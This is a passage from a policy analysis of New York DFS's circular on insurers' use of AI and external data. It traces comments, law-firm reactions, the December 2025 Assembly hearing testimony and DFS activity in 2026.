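DFS said that boards need not manage AI systems day to day, but it did not significantly change the text, which already gave directors considerable flexibility. A board can delegate its duties to committees or senior management if it arranges for regular reports that let it understand the main activities and risks. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that an insurer in a larger group can meet the underlying governance regulation through the group's own framework. The JD Supra note called it good news for middle-market companies that the expected framework depends on an insurer's size and complexity.

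The Academy's casualty committee asked about confidentiality and argued that protection would encourage insurers to share more detail about their tests. DFS said only that it intended to protect the trade secrets of insurers and vendors. According to Locke Lord, an insurer that wants the trade-secret exception under the Freedom of Information Law must claim that disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to its competitive position.

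A pricing formula fits that exception well because a competitor could copy it, but test results fit less obviously. A table showing that an insurer approves 80% of one racial group and 60% of another could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, but a competitor would learn little from it about how to price a policy. The insurer might have to argue that a competitor could learn something about the model from the results, or find another exception. A cautious insurer therefore has a reason to submit no more than DFS asks for, which is what the Academy hoped to avoid.

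### Notices and corrections

The final text keeps the draft's list of what insurers must disclose about an adverse decision. Mayer Brown reports that DFS may treat a failure to disclose this information as an unfair trade practice.

Law firms differ on who gets a notice and when. Mayer Brown, like Alvarez and colleagues, describes notice as a response to an adverse decision. Alston & Bird writes that insurers must give notice before they use the tools, and add the details of any adverse decision. Asrow similarly testified that insurers should tell consumers that they use external data or AI, and provide further information after an adverse decision. Her account fits Alston & Bird's reading better, although she did not say when the first notice should go out. Given this disagreement, an insurer that waits to give notice until it rejects someone is taking a risk.

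Insurers can also find it hard to give a specific reason because, as the JD Supra note pointed out, a decision may result from a combination of factors. For example, a model might add nothing to a premium for night driving or a new car alone, but add $300 when both apply. An accurate notice would have to explain the combination. The note also warned that the best underwriters keep their methods secret, and that insurers would need a way to explain decisions without giving away their competitive advantage. DFS made no exception for secret methods, and an insurer can't use a vendor's trade secrets to justify a vague notice.

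In the draft, DFS wanted insurers to disclose objective criteria for accelerated underwriting, such as age or coverage limits. The Academy's life subcommittee similarly worried that competitors might be able to reverse-engineer a company's method, and asked how much detail DFS wanted. DFS later expanded the disclosure, telling insurers to publish the criteria prominently in relevant advertisements as well as during the application. Age and coverage limits reveal little about a model, so disclosing them probably does insurers little harm.

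DFS also set a 15-day deadline for telling applicants why they did not qualify for the faster process. Insurers sometimes move applicants to traditional underwriting at random to compare the results of the two methods. The subcommittee suggested telling these applicants that the reason was "quality assurance" or something similar. In the draft, DFS had asked only that the notice not imply that their health or other underwriting criteria were the reason.

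When data is wrong, DFS expects the insurer to report the error to the vendor and remove the data from its own system. The life subcommittee preferred the approach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law under which the insurer would tell applicants how to contact the data source themselves. It reasoned that individuals have the most up-to-date information, for example when a prescription record is incorrect. DFS kept the insurer's duty. In the final text, it also tells life insurers that if applicants don't qualify for accelerated underwriting because of external data, they should have a way to review that data for accuracy.

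Applicants are often the first to recognize an error, as the subcommittee said, but they may not be able to get it fixed. Bell described credit reports as notoriously hard to correct and said that many consumers give up. He added that for most other kinds of consumer data, people lack even the right of inspection that the federal law provides. An insurer that buys data regularly has more influence over the vendor than an applicant does. The Academy's example also became less persuasive once prescription drug data no longer counted as external data.

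Consumer Reports supported the notices but doubted that consumers could use them. It wanted plain language and, ideally, specific steps a customer could take to get a better result. It modeled this on guidance from Singapore's financial regulator, which recommends telling people what change would have altered the decision. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that driving less than 8,000 miles a year would have lowered the premium by $150. This would be more useful than saying that "driving data" affected the price, but customers cannot change every factor.

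Consumer Reports also wanted people to have the right to request human review of an automated decision. It cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the Singapore guidance as precedents, and acknowledged that such a right might require regulatory changes beyond the circular. DFS added neither this right nor the guidance on helpful notices, and Bell was still asking for both in December 2025.

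Some life insurance applicants get a partial substitute for a right to human review. Alvarez and colleagues explain that when an insurer turns someone down for accelerated underwriting, it should continue with the ordinary process during the notice period, which gives the applicant a second assessment by more traditional means. Under the circular, a car insurance customer whose premium rises because of a model has only the insurer's complaint procedure. Asrow told the Assembly committees that financial companies still rarely deploy AI without any manual processes alongside it. If so, a right to human review might cost insurers little for now, but customers can't insist on a review just because an insurer has staff who could do one.

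## Reaction after adoption, from July 2024 to 2026

Most early commentary on the final text came from law firms that advise insurers. Their assessments differ less than they seem to, because the firms didn't all compare the text with the same thing.

On July 12, 2024, Alvarez and colleagues compared the adopted letter with the draft and found "only minimal changes". Three days later, Debevoise found "a few key updates" in a text that largely kept the draft's language. Both descriptions are fair. DFS limited testing to the protected classes that an insurer can identify or infer, which took only a few sentences but made the tests much more practical.

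Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green focused more on how DFS had answered its critics. They wrote in Workforce Bulletin that the agency "did not back down", and cited its replies on boards, vendors and the meaning of discrimination. The trade site InsuranceNewsNet published a version under Frances M. Green's name, *Insurers in the crosshairs over AI* (2024), on August 7. Their description is more accurate for those three subjects than for testing, where DFS made some concessions.

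Locke Lord compared the circular with the NAIC model bulletin and concluded that it "does not follow" the bulletin, apart from the clause on vendor contracts. The difference matters most to insurers that operate in many states. Thirteen jurisdictions had adopted the bulletin by July 2024, according to Alvarez and colleagues, so a national insurer might already have built a governance program around it. The insurer could reuse much of that program in New York but would still have to add the discrimination tests and the search for alternatives.

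All four firms earn fees from compliance work, so they have little reason to call the new expectations easy to meet. Debevoise warned that the testing requirements "may require significant investments" and advised insurers to start securing staff and money. The warning about cost is plausible given how much testing DFS wants. Epstein Becker Green's lawyers recommended "the help of counsel". None of the four firms' notes quotes an insurer, so they are better evidence of what the letter requires than of how the industry felt about it.

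Coverage in the general press was blunter. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reported that insurers "must verify" that their use of data and AI isn't discriminatory. That overstates the legal force of a circular letter, but a company expecting a DFS examiner would probably read one much the same way.

Debevoise thought the circular was likely to affect AI regulation outside New York and perhaps outside insurance, and Epstein Becker Green's lawyers were sure that other insurance regulators would follow DFS's lead. There is little sign of this so far, and the NAIC bulletin has spread much more clearly than New York's three-step assessment.

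### A new superintendent and an Assembly hearing

By late 2025 Adrienne Harris had left DFS, and Governor Kathy Hochul had appointed Kaitlin Asrow as acting superintendent. Asrow had run the department's Research and Innovation Division for the previous four years, and her team there had worked with the Insurance Division on the circular.

On December 16, 2025, she testified in Albany before the Assembly's committees on insurance and on science and technology. The New York State Assembly's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2025) cited the circular as background and said the committees wanted to know how insurers in the state were using AI in underwriting and pricing, and what safeguards prevented discrimination. It also mentioned consumers' worries about a lack of human oversight. David Weprin and Steven Otis chaired the hearing. Only invited witnesses could speak, for five minutes each.

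Asrow (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance*, told the committees that it is "not typical" for DFS to seek comments on a circular letter, and that it had done so because the area was new. DFS could have issued the January draft as final guidance, and would then have received the objections only after insurers were expected to comply.

She also defended DFS's decision to work through existing law. She said that many of the laws it enforces apply equally to manual and automated decisions, just as the same traffic laws apply to cars with manual and automatic transmissions. DFS had not adopted AI-specific requirements, although she did not rule them out if new risks arose.

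The comparison works well for the ban on unfair discrimination, which applies whether an underwriter or a model rejects an applicant. It works less well for the circular's testing procedure, because an insurer whose staff make the same decisions from traditional information, without AI or external data, is not told to run a three-step assessment first. Asrow could answer that the procedure only helps insurers show compliance with laws that already bind them, though that distinction may matter little to an insurer paying for the tests.

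### How DFS plans to check compliance

DFS's market conduct examinations check how insurers treat policyholders. Asrow testified that as soon as DFS issued the circular, it assigned staff from several parts of the department to draft a framework for assessing insurers' adherence in these examinations. Seventeen months after adoption, she described the work as "still early".

The framework's first purpose seems to be to gather information. Asrow said it would help DFS understand how much a company uses AI in underwriting and pricing, and how it is preparing for and carrying out that work. Over time, DFS could compare insurers, identify good practices and common difficulties, and perhaps change its approach. She did not give the number of examinations or any findings from them.

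Examiners will have to deal with questions that the circular leaves to insurers, such as how large a disparity counts as disproportionate. If examiners keep challenging similar ratios, insurers will learn roughly how large a disparity DFS considers too large. But they will learn it company by company unless DFS publishes its findings, and Asrow did not promise that it would.

On enforcement, she said that DFS may investigate an insurer and hold it accountable if it finds that the insurer's use of AI is causing discrimination. Because the circular is only guidance, she said, an incomplete inventory of AI systems would not in itself be a violation, but missing records could leave an insurer with less evidence to defend a suspicious result.

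No enforcement action under the circular, and no bill to write its tests into statute, has come to light since the hearing. The lack of known enforcement doesn't show that insurers are complying, because DFS may not have examined enough of them or may have dealt with problems privately.

### Consumer Reports asks for more

Bell (2025), in testimony with the same title as Asrow's, called the circular "an important step forward". He repeated Consumer Reports' main requests from 2024, including coverage of claims and marketing and a right to human review. He expected winning that right to take considerable time because of the insurance industry's influence on lawmakers. He offered no evidence about how insurers had behaved since July 2024, which is understandable because the circular asks them to show their test records to DFS, not the public.

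Much of his testimony concerned two kinds of data. One was credit history. He cited a 2023 report in which the Consumer Federation of America analyzed August 2020 premiums from ten New York car insurers. Drivers with perfect records paid an average of $730 a year if their credit was excellent, $1,148 if it was fair and $2,097 if it was poor.

Bell's testimony contains no claims data, so the figures show the size of the surcharge but not whether it is actuarially justified. He expected industry witnesses to call credit history well established. He replied that credit scores "bake in" the effects of past redlining, in which banks and insurers avoided certain neighborhoods, and of discrimination in education and employment. Both arguments can be correct, because a score can predict claims accurately and still carry forward the effects of earlier discrimination.

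Consumer Reports preferred a simpler remedy than the circular's assessment. Bell supported Assembly bill A1273, introduced by Crystal Peoples-Stokes, which would ban credit history and other socioeconomic data from car insurance pricing and underwriting. The circular lets an insurer keep using a credit score if it has a legitimate explanation for the score's effects and can't find a suitable substitute, but the bill would ban the score even then. The bill would be easier to enforce, since an examiner would only have to check whether the insurer used the data. But insurers would lose a predictor even where no other variable was as accurate, and some drivers with good credit would probably pay more.

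The ban would not cover home insurance. A low credit score can raise home insurance premiums in New York by 75%, according to another Consumer Federation of America report that Bell cited. Consumer Reports had proposed nine rights for homeowners in October 2025, including the right to know which risk factors an insurer uses and access to coverage based on the risk of the property instead of the owner's finances. More than 43,000 people had signed a petition asking major insurers to adopt these rights.

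The other kind of data was telematics, information about driving that insurers collect through phones and devices in cars. Bell thought it could be fairer than credit history because it measures how people drive. But a 2021 Consumer Reports investigation had found that telematics programs may penalize people who drive to or from late shifts, a group that is disproportionately Black, Latino or low-income.

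Pricing based on night driving illustrates the choice in step 3 of the assessment. Suppose an insurer's AI system charges more for driving after midnight because crashes are more frequent then. The insurer has a legitimate explanation, but it should also check whether speed or phone use would predict claims nearly as well with less effect on night workers. Bell wanted insurers to test telematics algorithms for such effects and give the complete results to policyholders and elected officials as well as regulators. That would let outsiders check the work, but it would also expose insurers to the lawsuits and publicity that make them cautious about sharing results even with DFS.

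### The NAIC looks to Washington and to its own tool

In testimony signed by its president, North Dakota commissioner Jon Godfread, the NAIC made no specific request of New York and did not mention the circular. It described insurers' use of AI nationally, including surveys in which 92% of health insurers and 58% of life insurers reported that they were using AI or machine learning, planning to, or exploring it. These figures are a poor measure of actual use because they count insurers that were only exploring AI the same as those already relying on it. The surveys also ranged in date from 2022 to 2025. Neither Asrow nor the NAIC gave separate figures for New York, which DFS's examinations could provide.

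The NAIC's list of uses in underwriting and pricing includes "retention modeling", which estimates how likely a customer is to stay. Consumer Reports has objected to insurers setting prices by what customers will tolerate. The list shows that tools for this exist beyond the Allstate algorithm that Consumer Reports investigated, but it doesn't confirm the practice, because the NAIC does not describe how insurers use their retention models.

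The NAIC was also discussing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a standard way for state examiners to gather information about an insurer's AI systems and governance. The tool resembles the framework DFS was building for its own use. If New York keeps a separate framework, insurers that operate nationally may have to answer two overlapping sets of questions. State regulators had not agreed whether they also needed a new model law.

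The NAIC made one clear demand, which was that Congress not impose a broad federal moratorium on state AI regulation. It argued that a moratorium would undermine the frameworks states already use to protect consumers. A moratorium could cause difficulties for New York too. DFS might argue that the circular only interprets general insurance law, but many of its provisions are specific to AI systems, and a court would have to decide which of these facts determined whether the moratorium applied.

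### What the trade groups have left on record

Written testimony from the December hearing is available only from DFS, Consumer Reports and the NAIC. None was found from APCIA, NAMIC, the New York Insurance Association or the Life Insurance Council of New York. These groups may still have taken part, since Bell expected to hear from industry witnesses. The Assembly's video of the hearing could show whether they did.

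NAMIC had described its general view of AI rules two months earlier to a Florida House subcommittee. Its vice president of state affairs, Paul Martin, said that "if a practice is prohibited for a human to do", it is prohibited for AI too (Carrier Management, 2025). He added that insurers cannot use AI to get around a state's statutes or regulations. He and other witnesses said insurers had used some form of AI for more than 30 years.

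Martin was not discussing New York. Asrow made a similar point about existing law applying to new technology, but this principle would not settle the disputes in New York. People who accept it can still disagree about whether an insurer should have to test a model before using it, or replace an accurate variable with a less discriminatory one.

### New York in 2026

The Senate was working on a much broader measure, the proposed New York AI Act (S1169A, or A8884 in the Assembly). On January 15, 2026, it held a hearing on possible changes to the bill and on how AI was changing workplaces, business, industry and government services. The New York State Senate (2026) report on the six panels, published in May, names Otis, who had co-chaired the insurance hearing a month earlier, among the legislators. If a general AI law covered insurance decisions, it could overlap with the circular, and insurers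 would want to know whether following DFS's guidance was enough to comply with the law.

DFS spent much of the year on other uses of AI. On May 21 it issued two letters on cybersecurity. One concerned advanced models that could help attackers find and exploit software weaknesses faster, and the other listed measures companies should consider in response, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither letter was about underwriting or pricing. In June, Asrow told a Federal Reserve Bank of New York conference that DFS wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI adoption increased, according to Pizzolato's *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (2026).

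DFS, still led by Acting Superintendent Asrow, issued a request for information about AI agents in the week before December 7, 2026. Agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as comparing prices or canceling a subscription. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that DFS had seen financial institutions use them to automate insurance functions, among other things. DFS asked companies about agents' benefits and risks, the data they use, controls on their actions, and cybersecurity. It said the answers would inform future policy. The article lists the guidance on underwriting and pricing among DFS's existing AI policies and mentions no plan to revise it.

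The circular already covers agents that help set a premium or decide on an application. An agent that only answers customers' questions would probably fall outside it. An agent that asks applicants follow-up questions and passes the answers to a pricing model is harder to classify. If it questions some applicants more closely than others, it could affect their premiums, and an insurer that tested only the pricing model might miss the cause.
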